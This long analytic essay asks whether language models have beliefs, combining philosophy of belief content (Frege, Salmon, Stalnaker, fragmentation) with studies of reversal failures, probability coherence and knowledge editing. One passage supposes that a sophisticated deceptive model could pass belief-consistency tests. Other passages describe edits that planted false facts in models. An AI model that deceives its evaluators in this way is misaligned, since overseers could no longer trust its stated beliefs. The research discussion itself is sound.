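The researchers repeated the experiment in two others, with 500 cases in each of the three domains. One used positions from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The other asked which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average response. For new cases, the researchers inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse.

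For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The least capable models' choices also tended to follow z, but the relationship was weak and noisy. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

A harder test used framings left out of the fitting. The researchers fitted the equation to two of the three framings, for example thresholds and costs, and used it to predict the third, here the bets. To do this, they replaced the separate α and β for each prompt with a shared pair:

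logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

Here τⱼ is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as 1/3 for a bet at 2:1. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked "yes" decisions above "no" decisions almost perfectly and explained about 60–80% of the variation. This is better evidence of a single belief than the first test provides, because an observer who had never seen the model bet could predict its bets.

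Less capable models were harder to predict in a new framing. Their actual thresholds differed between supposedly equivalent prompts, and they often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act under the other two framings. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have one belief but not apply it on a consistent numerical scale. These framing effects were mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely.

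For the best models, a tester may need only one prompt instead of sixteen, because the question that asked for a numerical probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. But a stated probability can still leave out information. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate chat, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contained everything the model had worked out about the patient, the decision would not help to predict who was ill. It did help in all 16 combinations of model setting and medical task, reducing the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others.

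### What a good fit leaves open

Smolin and Wilder put all the evidence about a case in the prompt, so the models needed some general medical knowledge but did not have to recall anything about the patient from their weights. Using facts from the weights is often harder, as the reversal curse shows. All sixteen prompts for a case also gave the evidence in the same words. A model could pass this test and still fail to connect Jack Back with David Guetta.

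A good fit also doesn't show how the model stores its belief, or whether it stores one. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model could estimate the probability afresh each time and then apply the instructions. If sixteen equally competent doctors were each assigned one of the prompts and answered it for every patient, one number per patient might predict their answers very well, because they all read the same details and had similar training. Yet no single doctor's belief would lie behind all the answers.

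Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggests that models form part of the belief as they reason. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the answer. Answers given after one piece of reasoning also predicted answers given after another, though usually less well than they predicted other answers given after the same piece. So two conversations with the same model may involve similar but not identical beliefs.

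Yamin and colleagues point out that passing their tests shows only that a rational agent with the stated belief could have acted as the model did. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass. This limit matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model's statements are sincere than to someone who holds that to have a belief is to be predictable as a believer. On the second view, the fit between the model's actions and its stated belief is itself evidence of belief.

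### Negations, complements and conjunctions

A model's answers can be predictable from one number and still contradict each other. Suppose that a model's probabilities for "the patient is ill" and "the patient is not ill" always add up to 1.1. An observer who knows the first can predict the second exactly, but no consistent set of probabilities contains both. Testing for this requires comparing the probabilities themselves. Coherent probabilities must obey at least these rules:

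- P(A) + P(not A) = 1;
- P(A and B) is no greater than P(A);
- if A and B are logically equivalent, P(A) = P(B).

The last rule is the version of closure under logical equivalence that applies to degrees of belief. Nobody follows it for every pair of statements, because that would require logical omniscience, but the pairs in these tests are easy to recognise as equivalent.

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that earlier models often broke rules of probability, in systematic ways that resembled human errors. Recent models do better, though how much better depends on the test. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) asked GPT-5 how likely Trump and Biden were to win various states in 2020, as if the result were not yet known. GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates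 in a state added up to 1 almost exactly, while human participants' totals were off by 0.25 on average. GPT-5 rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

The near-perfect sums are less impressive than they look, because GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so its earlier answers to them were all still visible. When it gave a probability for Biden in Ohio after one for Trump in Ohio, it could subtract the earlier answer from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues also asked about every conjunction in two logically equivalent orders, "A and B" and "B and A", but did not report whether the order changed the answer.

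Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared equivalent statements more directly. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning switched off, a text and three labels, and told it that exactly one label applied. They then asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was either Y or Z. The last two questions must have the same answer, yet the model's probabilities for them differed by 0.106 on average.

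Li and colleagues measured these probabilities by comparing how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". By this measure, the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model leaned towards "no" for both in 196 of 480 pairs. When the researchers asked the model to write down its probabilities instead, the average difference fell to 0.122, and answering "yes" to both became the more common mistake. Because the two methods give opposite errors, it is hard to attribute either error to the model's beliefs. Li and colleagues also didn't test paraphrases that keep a statement's meaning, so some of the difference may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

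### Separate chats and shared chats

Models are much more coherent when they answer related questions together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked three models about future events and checked their answers against three rules, including the rule that different descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. When each question had its own chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. These counts don't distinguish large violations from small ones, and chance differences between chats can produce the small ones.

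Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the violations by asking 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return falling within a certain range, with one event per chat. They calculated the profit, per unit staked, that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. Changing each probability by at most this amount is enough to make the whole set coherent, and no smaller limit would be enough. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. The separate probabilities add up to 0.0334 less than the combined one, so changing each of the three numbers by about 0.011 would remove the conflict.

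The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, needed its answers changed by 0.2 percentage points on average to become coherent, while Mistral Small 3.2 needed about 20. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost vanished. Its errors in separate chats were mostly not random, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repeats. But irrelevant remarks could make it up to about ten times less coherent. One of the most harmful was a user's comment that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". This comment accompanied questions about both an event and its complement, so a model that moved both answers towards 70% would contradict itself.

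Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting common representation behind their answers in different chats. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because a model might have such a representation and express it unreliably, as people do. Still, coherence within one chat is weak evidence of a prior belief, because the model can read its earlier answers and make the later ones fit.

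Newer models can be coherent across separate chats as well. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

In this formula, z stands for each possible state of something that affects X, such as whether the source of a report is careful or careless. Suppose a model thinks a source is careful with probability 0.7, and that its report is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The model should then give the report a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate chat and compared the direct answer with the calculated one. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

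Other models had larger gaps. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from changes in wording, so averaging its answers over several wordings would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remained no matter how Potash worded the questions, which suggests that the model's judgments themselves conflicted.

Potash's prompts, like Smolin and Wilder's, contained the evidence, so models could more easily give coherent answers without a shared belief behind them. When Potash stated every relevant probability in the prompt, all seven models were close to coherent on the artificial problems, because separate calculations agree if they are all correct. A test of beliefs stored in the weights would have to use separate chats and ask about things the model can't work out from the prompt. Filbry and colleagues' forecasting questions come closer to this, and the models' answers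 to them conflicted much more often.

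## Fine-grained, coarse-grained or fragmented beliefs: which account fits the cases

The best models come close to acting on a single belief when the evidence is in the prompt, but the same model may answer one question correctly and an equivalent one wrongly when the fact is in its weights. An account of what models believe has to cover both behaviors. The table compares the six kinds of case described so far.

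| Case | What stays the same | What changes | Could the model lack the identity or equivalence? | Does the failure disappear when the fact is in context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The fact | Which end of it the question starts from | No, training supplied it | Yes: GPT-3 models scored at least 96.7% |
| Aliases | The person and the question | The name | Yes: Pythia-12B barely beat chance at matching names | Probably: GPT-3 scored 100% on aliases with an edited fact in the prompt |
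| Descriptions | The person and the question | Whether the question names or describes the person | No, if the tester has checked both facts | Yes with two facts, not quite with four |
| Edits | The new fact | Which consequence the question asks about | Sometimes | Partly: GPT-3 scored 31.0% on logical consequences |
| Paraphrase and translation | The fact | The wording or the language | Hardly for a paraphrase, perhaps for a translation | No: answers vary even on maths problems that state all their facts |
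| Bets and probabilities | The evidence | The framing | Hardly, since it takes only a little arithmetic | The evidence was always in context, and the best models were mostly consistent |

Failures with aliases are the only ones whose leading explanation is that the model doesn't know two names refer to the same thing. This matters because philosophers designed most of their accounts for people like Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman.

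### Senses, guises and inner sentences

On Frege's account, a proposition consists of senses, which are ways of thinking of things. The sense of "Aristotle" might be "the pupil of Plato who tutored Alexander". For Pythia-12B, the sense of "Jack Back" may be little more than "someone called Jack Back", while the sense of "David Guetta" includes a good deal about music. If so, "Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" express different propositions, and the model believes only the first.

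Nathan Salmon's account puts the difference elsewhere. A name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, so the two sentences about the DJ express the same one. But a believer always grasps a proposition in some particular way, or under some "guise". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Salmon's analysis of "A believes p" as follows:

for some way w of grasping propositions, A grasps p by means of w, and BEL(A, p, w)

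Here BEL is a relation between a believer, a proposition and a guise, and believing a proposition under one guise is enough to believe it. Lois therefore believes that Clark Kent can fly, because she believes that proposition under the guise she associates with "Superman". Salmon explains that "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" sounds false because it suggests that she would accept the sentence "Clark Kent can fly". Likewise, on this account, Pythia-12B believes that Jack Back is a DJ, but not under a guise that helps it answer a question about "Jack Back".

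Salmon's account has trouble explaining behaviour. Suppose Superman's enemy Lex Luthor believes that he should hide if Superman is nearby. He sees Clark Kent and doesn't hide, although on this account he now believes that Superman is nearby. David Braun, who defends a similar account, replies that we should expect Lex to combine the two beliefs only if he thinks of "Superman is nearby" in matching ways in both.

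That restriction fits what Balesni and colleagues suspect about the two-hop failures they observed, although it can look like an ad hoc repair. They suspect that the models represent Hay, Russ's invented spouse, differently when producing the name than when reading it. If they are right, a model has two mismatched guises for one person with one name.

A third account treats belief as a relation to something like a sentence. Its defenders usually mean a sentence in an inner code, not an English one, since a Czech who has never heard of English can believe that Superman can fly. On this account, two names could give a language model the same belief if its early layers turned both into the same internal representation, as they seem to do for some of the names that Sakata and colleagues tested.

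All three accounts fit the alias cases. They allow a perfectly rational believer to accept a fact under one name and not under another, and they explain why learning that the names belong to the same person would help.

### How fine the contents would have to be

Reversal is harder for these accounts to explain because "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and its reversal contain the same expressions with the same senses. A defender could still count two propositions, since the parts of a structured proposition can be ordered, just as (3, 5) and (5, 3) are different pairs. The model would then believe one and not the other.

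Only the models' failure supports treating the two sentences as different propositions. People who understand both sentences and believe one also believe the other, so we would be adding word order to the content of beliefs just to describe that failure. This wouldn't explain the failure, because we would still need to know why a believer in one proposition can't infer the other.

Paraphrases make the problem worse for the fine-grained account. If a model says that *Homeland* "premiered on" Showtime but "originally aired on" HBO, the contents of its beliefs would have to differ with the choice of verb. A model that answers seven wordings of the same question might need seven beliefs with different contents.

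Williamson's *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles* describes a human case with a similar implication for senses. "Furze" and "gorse" are English words for the same shrub. Pat learned each word by seeing samples, and she recognises the plant equally well under either. But she knows that some species look alike, so she worries slightly that the words might apply to two different species. She is therefore a little more confident that furze is furze than that furze is gorse. If this requires a difference in sense, the senses differ only because the words do. Williamson objects that such senses are redundant, because we already have the words and their public meanings.

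Williamson also points out that fine-grained senses make it hard to compare a person's beliefs before and after learning something. When Pat learns that furze is gorse, at least one of the two words presumably changes its sense for her, so she can no longer express exactly what she used to believe. The same would happen to a model trained on "Jack Back is David Guetta". To tell which of the model's beliefs the training changed, a tester needs contents that stay the same before and after it.

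Even if belief contents are as fine-grained as sentences, they don't distinguish all the cases. Llama 3.2 3B answered the same final question correctly far less often after a long argument than without one. The model's belief may have changed in some of these conversations, but dividing the question's meaning more finely could not explain the difference.

### Why Frege's distinction doesn't save substitution

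Frege's account is attractive partly because it seems to protect the rule of substitution, since it implies that names inside belief reports refer to their senses. Goodman and Lederman (2019) argue in *Sense, reference and substitution* that this defence fails.

The defence treats apparent counterexamples as equivocations. "If Jane has tenure, then Jane has tenure" can be used to say something false if the speaker means two different Janes, but nobody blames logic for that. Goodman and Lederman's argument has three steps:

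1. Suppose substitution is valid. Then so is this instance: if Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hammurabi knew that Hesperus is Phosphorus, provided he knew that Hesperus is Hesperus.
2. Only truths can be known. So if Kripke knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hesperus is Phosphorus.
3. From these two it follows that if Kripke knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hammurabi also knew that Hesperus is Phosphorus, provided he knew that Hesperus is Hesperus.

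A follower of Frege thinks that the third sentence is false, since Kripke knows about the identity and Hammurabi didn't. Equivocation can't be the reason, because every name in the third sentence stands inside a report of what someone knows, so on Frege's account each name refers to the same sense throughout. The third sentence is therefore not valid. Since it follows from the first two, and the second is hard to deny, the first isn't valid either.

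One reply is to restrict substitution to sentences in which each name always stands inside the same number of reports. Goodman and Lederman grant that the restricted rule may be a good one. But they deny that a rule is sound just because it has no counterexamples among the permitted sentences. "If someone knows that P, then not P" has none either, because the restriction excludes all its instances.

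This shows that anyone who holds Frege's account of belief reports has to give up substitution as a general law, though it isn't meant as an objection to the account. In a test of a language model, the tester is in Kripke's position and the model is in Hammurabi's. The tester knows that Jack Back is David Guetta, and the model knows that Guetta is a DJ, but on Frege's account it doesn't follow that the model knows that Jack Back is a DJ. The known-identity version of closure isn't affected, because it requires the same believer to know both the identity and the fact.

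### A single set of possible worlds

On the coarse-grained account, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Let B be the set of worlds compatible with everything a believer believes. They believe P if P is true in every world in B, or B ⊆ P for short. This has three consequences:

- If P and Q are true in the same worlds, believing one is believing the other.
- If P implies Q, then P ⊆ Q. So if B ⊆ P, then B ⊆ Q, and the believer believes everything that P implies.
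- If B ⊆ P and B ⊆ Q, every world in B makes both true, so the believer also believes "P and Q" and whatever follows from the two together.

On the coarse-grained account, anyone who believes a fact believes it under every equivalent description. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Take the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so if the hypothesis is true, it has the same content on this account as "2 + 2 = 4". Anyone who believed that 2 + 2 = 4 in 1859, when Riemann proposed the hypothesis, would already have believed the hypothesis.

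In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker replies that the ignorance is about words. The sentence that states the hypothesis could have meant something else, so the fact that it expresses a truth is contingent. On his view, mathematicians believed the necessary truth before anyone had a proof, but they didn't know that this sentence expressed it.

The standard objection is that the believer did know what the words in the sentence meant. The sentence expresses a truth in every world where its words have those meanings. So if B contains only such worlds, the believer already knows that the sentence is true, and the account again implies logical omniscience, this time about which sentences are true.

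Stalnaker's reply works better for aliases than for mathematics. Pythia-12B plausibly doesn't know who "Jack Back" refers to, so B includes worlds in which the name belongs to an actor. This is ordinary ignorance about a word, and we can describe it without positing two propositions about Guetta.

When a model fails to reverse a fact, it is hard to identify a word that it didn't understand. The models that could say what Daphne Barrington directed used her name and the film's title correctly in that direction, and GPT-3 models could reverse such a sentence when it was in the prompt.

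The description cases are even clearer evidence against representing a model's beliefs as a single set of worlds. If John Lennon performed "Imagine" and was married to Yoko Ono in every world compatible with the model's beliefs, then the performer of "Imagine" was married to Ono in all of those worlds too. On this account, a model that believes both facts must also believe the conclusion. But the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models often failed questions that combined two facts after correctly answering a question about each one.

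### Whether the judgments are mistaken

Perhaps we should doubt our verdicts about what people like Lois believe, instead of designing contents to fit them. Williamson's main example is Penny, who learned "furze" from plants in flower and "gorse" from dull brown ones. She accepts "Furze has yellow flowers" but not "Gorse has yellow flowers". The two words mean the same when we use them, and the reports "Penny believes that furze has yellow flowers" and "Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers" combine their words in the same way. So the reports should have the same meaning, and both should be true, even though we are tempted to accept the first and deny the second.

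Williamson traces the temptation to the rule of thumb that people accept a sentence if and only if they believe what it says. The rule is quick and usually right, but it can mislead, just as camouflage can fool a visual system that uses colour boundaries to find the edges of objects. Because the rule depends on a sentence's wording, it can lead people to opposite verdicts about the same proposition. Williamson warns that philosophers who build their theories to fit all such verdicts may be overfitting to bad data.

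There is some independent reason to distrust our intuitions about substitution. "Clark went into the phone booth and Superman came out" sounds true, and swapping the names seems to make it false, even though the sentence doesn't report anyone's beliefs. Jennifer Saul argues from such examples that our resistance to substitution can simply be a mistake. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that writers who are well aware of an identity also resist the swap. For example, a historian who knew that Leningrad and St. Petersburg are the same city wrote that Shostakovich always signalled his connections to the traditions of St. Petersburg, even if he was forced to live in Leningrad. Replacing "Leningrad" with "St. Petersburg" would remove the contrast the historian was drawing.

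Testers who count a correct completion as knowledge and a wrong one as ignorance rely on Williamson's rule of thumb. If Williamson is right, Pythia-12B may believe that Jack Back is a DJ even though it calls him an actor. It may also believe the opposite, just as Penny can know a proposition under one guise and doubt it under another.

This is a useful warning about the word "believes", but it doesn't help predict what the model will answer next. For that, Williamson suggests representing how things look to Penny by pretending that the two words are independent and adding impossible worlds in which furze and gorse are different plants. Penny rules those worlds out when she learns that furze is gorse. The same device would work for "Jack Back", but not for a one-way fact, because the model that fails to reverse the fact about Barrington has no further identity to learn.

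### Fragments and access tables

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis wrote that he had once believed three things about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world makes all three true. Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs were fragmented, so they appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

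Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes behaviour that would support attributing fragmented beliefs to Lewis. When someone asks him for north on Nassau Street, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the track. It is as if he had two maps and used a different one in each place. This describes him better than a single inconsistent set of beliefs would, because each map is coherent and he acts sensibly on it. He doesn't act confused, as he would if he thought Princeton's layout was geometrically impossible.

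Another of Egan's examples involves no inconsistency. Lucille can't answer "What was the name of the youngest von Trapp child?", but when someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Both questions require the same information. Finer-grained contents can't explain the difference, because she has the right content but can use it to answer only one of the questions.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe such believers with what they call access tables, which list the information available under each condition. Below is a small access table for the fact that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The scores are averages over many invented people like her. The first three come from Llama 3 8B after training on sentences that put the name first, and the last comes from GPT-3 models.

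| Question | Is the information available? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Daphne Barrington? | Yes | 94.4% |
| Who directed the film? | No | 2.7% |
| Which of these four people directed the film? | Mostly | 78.3% |
| Who directed the film, given a sentence that states the fact name-first? | Yes | At least 96.7% |

The proposition is the same in every row and does not depend on word order. Formally, each row pairs a condition with a set of worlds. Barrington is the director in every world in the first set, but the second set also includes worlds in which someone else is the director.

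Several other cases fit this pattern. Egan describes a friend who, when the power went out during a film, went upstairs to check email on a computer that also needed mains power. The friend knew enough to see that this wouldn't work but didn't use that knowledge, much like a model that knows who performed "Imagine" and whom Lennon married but doesn't combine the two facts. The model that Slocum and colleagues taught a false law of gravity resembles Lewis in Princeton, because it relied on the law in one task and rejected it in another.

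The conditions in the table have to include tasks as well as times and places. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player who gives terrible advice. Since the player can play well and advise badly at the same time, two fragments must be able to guide different parts of his behaviour at once.

Fragmentation also helps explain why editing a fact in a model can change some related answers and not others. Egan argues that new evidence must often update only some fragments. If all new evidence updated every fragment, fragmentation would soon disappear, and it would be a mystery how it ever arose. An AlphaEdit change looks like such a partial update, since it reached all the tested aliases, a fifth of the logical consequences and none of the descriptions. Chalmers describes an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see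 the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name.

Fragmentation alone doesn't solve the problem of the Riemann hypothesis, because a necessary truth holds in every world and therefore throughout every fragment. But fragmentation can rescue Stalnaker's reply about words. Mathematicians might know what each part of the sentence means but have that information spread over several fragments, which a proof would bring together.

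### What fragmentation has to predict

An access table with enough rows can fit any behaviour. If a model calls Jack Back an actor on Monday and a DJ on Tuesday, we can add a row for each day. But a table whose conditions are too specific only lists what the believer does without explaining it, a problem Elga and Rayo raise themselves. The problem is especially serious for language models, because a tester can run thousands of prompts and give each its own row.

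The account therefore has to choose a few kinds of condition in advance and apply them to new facts. One simple proposal, that a fact is available whenever the question contains the part that came first in training, is wrong. It fits all the Llama results in the small table, since the multiple-choice question includes Barrington's name among the options. But it also implies that a model trained on description-first sentences should do well when a multiple-choice question gives the description, and Llama 3 8B scored 31.4% there, close to chance.

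Lin and colleagues' explanation is that models start from names when names are available. This adds a condition to the fragmentation account, but they had separate evidence for it in the facts that models wrote down before choosing. A fragmentation account should develop in roughly this way, with each new condition supported by evidence other than the score it has to explain.

The fragmented account also predicts that two facts available together should combine, because each fragment is supposed to be consistent and closed under implication. With both facts in the prompt, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered every two-fact question correctly. But Kimi made mistakes with four facts in the prompt, and models' answers to maths problems vary with the wording, although the problems state everything needed. Models don't always draw the consequences of information that is available all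 at once, so a realistic account has to allow for mistakes in reasoning as well as for fragments.

The most demanding test would copy the one Smolin and Wilder used for bets. A tester would draw up the table from half of the facts and use it to predict the answers about the other half. The tester would then compare these predictions with those of a model that has a single number for how well the language model knows each fact, plus noise. If the table predicted no better than this model, there would be no reason to posit fragments.

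Reversal would probably pass this test easily, because the direction of training makes a large and regular difference. Paraphrases might well fail it, because rewording hardly changed average accuracy on most benchmarks, which suggests that no kind of wording gives reliably better access to a fact than the others.

Egan also mentions the constraint that fragments should correspond to something in the believer's actual mechanisms. This is difficult to check in people, but researchers can examine a language model's internals. In a one-layer network, training on "AB" changes one entry in a table but not the entry for the reverse question. In larger models, back-patching corrected the answers to many two-hop questions that the models had failed, without changing any weights. Both results support the view that a model can have information it can't use for certain questions, although the evidence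 about separate storage in large models is still indirect.

### Missing information and missing access

The cause of a failure can often be inferred from what fixes it. Pythia-12B doesn't know that Jack Back is David Guetta, so telling it this rules out possibilities it had left open. If that corrects its answer about Jack Back, the model lacked information. A list of four possible directors of a film also rules out almost everyone, but guessing from it would be right only a quarter of the time. When the list raises the score from 2.7% to 78.3%, most of the gain must therefore come from information already in the weights. The information must also already be in the weights when a model answers a two-hop question correctly after writing the intermediate step itself.

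By this standard, most alias failures in the weaker models are a matter of content, and either a fine-grained account or Stalnaker's remark about words can describe them. Fragmentation better describes reversal failures and two-hop failures with known facts. For edits, the better description depends on which consequence of the new fact is tested. Anyone who has the new fact about Prince, and knows that his full name is Prince Roger Nelson, has the information needed to name Prince Roger Nelson's siblings, but not necessarily the siblings' mother.

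We don't need fine-grained or fragmented beliefs to explain how the strongest models, at least, handle bets and thresholds, because one number per case predicted most of their decisions. We would expect this if a model had a single coarse-grained belief, held with some degree of confidence.

The accounts can also be combined. Lewis and Stalnaker represented each fragment as a set of possible worlds, but Egan notes that a fragment could equally be a set of propositions that are as fine-grained as we like. A model might not know a person's alias and also have trouble retrieving what it does know about that person. So how fine-grained the contents of beliefs are is a separate question from whether beliefs form one body of information or several, and most of the evidence from language models bears on the second question.

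### Whether "belief" still applies

The more rows an access table needs, the less natural it is to say simply that the model believes the fact. Chalmers suggests that a stable correct answer indicates a true belief and a stable wrong answer a false one. A model whose verdict depends on the prompt has no stable belief. Chalmers compares such cases with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but may have one relative to a context.

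This seems right for many of the cases, but it covers very different kinds of prompt-dependence. One model might always name the film when given the director but never the director when given the film. Another might change its answer under trivial rewording, with no regular pattern. An access table describes the first model well, but there may be little to say about the second beyond how often it is right.

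Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a stricter standard. They look for an internal representation of truth, a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in deciding what to write. Such a representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
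- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability, and it doesn't change when a sentence is rephrased with the same meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, so that altering it changes the output in the expected way.

They argue that no single criterion is enough. An earlier classifier of models' internal states identified true statements with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the tests included negated sentences, so it had been accurate without detecting truth. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a classifier that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks truth.

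One of their examples of coherence is that "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same result as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A fact that the model can recall in only one direction might still pass this reversal test, because a classifier reads the model's state after a complete statement, with both things already mentioned. That is closer to multiple choice than to an open question. A model might mark both orders of the Barrington sentence as true and still be unable to produce her name. It would then meet the four criteria for having the belief, although its answers to half of the open questions suggest that it doesn't have it.

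Herrmann and Levinstein turned to internal states partly because they thought behaviour would reveal too little. They pointed out that models can't collect winnings, so bets are a poor way to elicit their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this argument. The strongest models' decisions about imaginary bets closely fit their stated probabilities, so these models' behaviour is now better evidence of what they believe than it was in 2024.

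Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether a model ought to be coherent at all. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational rather than irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster. It is trained to match text that is full of contradictions, and an internal state that does this well isn't defective for being false. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard of correctness for these states. They can then be beliefs, and norms of coherence apply to them.

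On this view, Pythia-12B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL don't violate any norm when their beliefs fail to be closed, as when they call Jack Back an actor or miss the consequences of an edit, because they weren't trained for truthfulness. The norms do apply to GPT-5. They also apply to a truth-tuned model after an edit, regardless of how it acquired the new belief, so it ought to make its other beliefs consistent with that one.

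It is less clear how to tell whether a model meets the norms. Hofweber and colleagues define its degree of belief in p from the probabilities of its answers to "Is it the case that p?":

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of answers that agree, such as "yes" or "sure", and ds(p) is that of answers that disagree. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, and the rest goes to evasive replies, the degree of belief is 0.75. But Li and colleagues found that a measure of this kind and the probabilities a model writes down can err in opposite directions. Until we know which better reflects what the model will do, a violation may come from the measure rather than from the model's beliefs.

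Interpretationists can avoid some of these difficulties, because they ask only which beliefs would best explain the model's behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider this view alongside representationalism, which ties belief to internal representations. They find some evidence, particularly from strategic games, that language models meet the criteria for having a mind, but judge it inconclusive.

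For particular facts, the interpretationist view gives fairly definite results. GPT-5 recalled stored facts only somewhat less often when asked in reverse, and the gap nearly closed when it could think first, so it makes sense to say that it believes these facts and sometimes fails to recall them. We need only say that Pythia-12B doesn't know who Jack Back is. The fine-tuned Llama model is the hard case, because if we say it believes that Barrington directed the film, we would expect it to correctly answer a question that it almost always gets wrong. We can predict its answers better by saying which questions it can use the information for.

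## Counting what a model knows when its answers depend on the wording

Most tests of factual knowledge have one question per fact, and the score is the share of right answers. If a model can use a fact to answer some questions but not others, its score depends on which questions the test includes. A tester can instead ask several questions about each fact, but combining the answers then requires deciding what counts as knowing a fact.

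### Four rules for one set of answers

Suppose a tester wants to count how many of five musicians' birthplaces a model knows. Each musician has a usual name and a less common one. The tester asks about each name in two wordings, "Where was … born?" and "What is the birthplace of …?" The table shows invented results.

| Musician | Usual name, first wording | Usual name, second wording | Other name, first wording | Other name, second wording |
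|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

If the first column is the standard question, there are four obvious ways to score the model:

- Standard wording: it knows the facts it gets right in the first column, which are three of the five, or 60%.
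- Any wording: it knows the facts it gets right at least once, or 80%.
- Every wording: it knows only the facts it always gets right, or 20%.
- Average: it gave 8 right answers to 20 questions, or 40%.

As the tester adds wordings, the any-wording score can never fall and the every-wording score can never rise. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would pass the every-wording rule on 66% of facts with four wordings but only 35% with ten. Under either rule, scores from tests with different numbers of wordings are therefore not comparable.

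The choice of rule can also change which model looks better. A second model that is always right about A and B and always wrong about the others would score 40% by all four rules. The first model beats it when a correct answer is required for the standard wording or for at least one wording, ties with it when scores are averaged over wordings, and loses when a correct answer is required for every wording.

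Real scores also vary with the counting rule. In the preliminary experiment by Nishida and colleagues, which used 14,489 pairs of names, Pythia-12B scores 49% when only the standard name counts, 53% when a correct answer for either name is enough, 30% when both answers must be correct, and 41% when the scores for the two names are averaged.

### Choosing a rule

On Salmon's account, believing a proposition under one guise is enough to believe it, so the any-wording rule fits as long as the right answer wasn't a guess. The rule also fits the coarse-grained account, on which the model has the belief but fails the other questions because, for example, it doesn't know a name.

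If swapping one name for the other changes the proposition, as on Frege's account, the tester has been counting the wrong things. The table then contains ten propositions about birthplaces, two for each musician. The model knows five of them if a correct answer to one wording is enough, and three if it must answer both wordings correctly.

Someone who thinks the model's beliefs are fragmented should report the four columns separately (60%, 40%, 40% and 20%), because a single figure doesn't show which questions elicit the facts. The every-wording rule fits the view that only a stable answer shows a belief.

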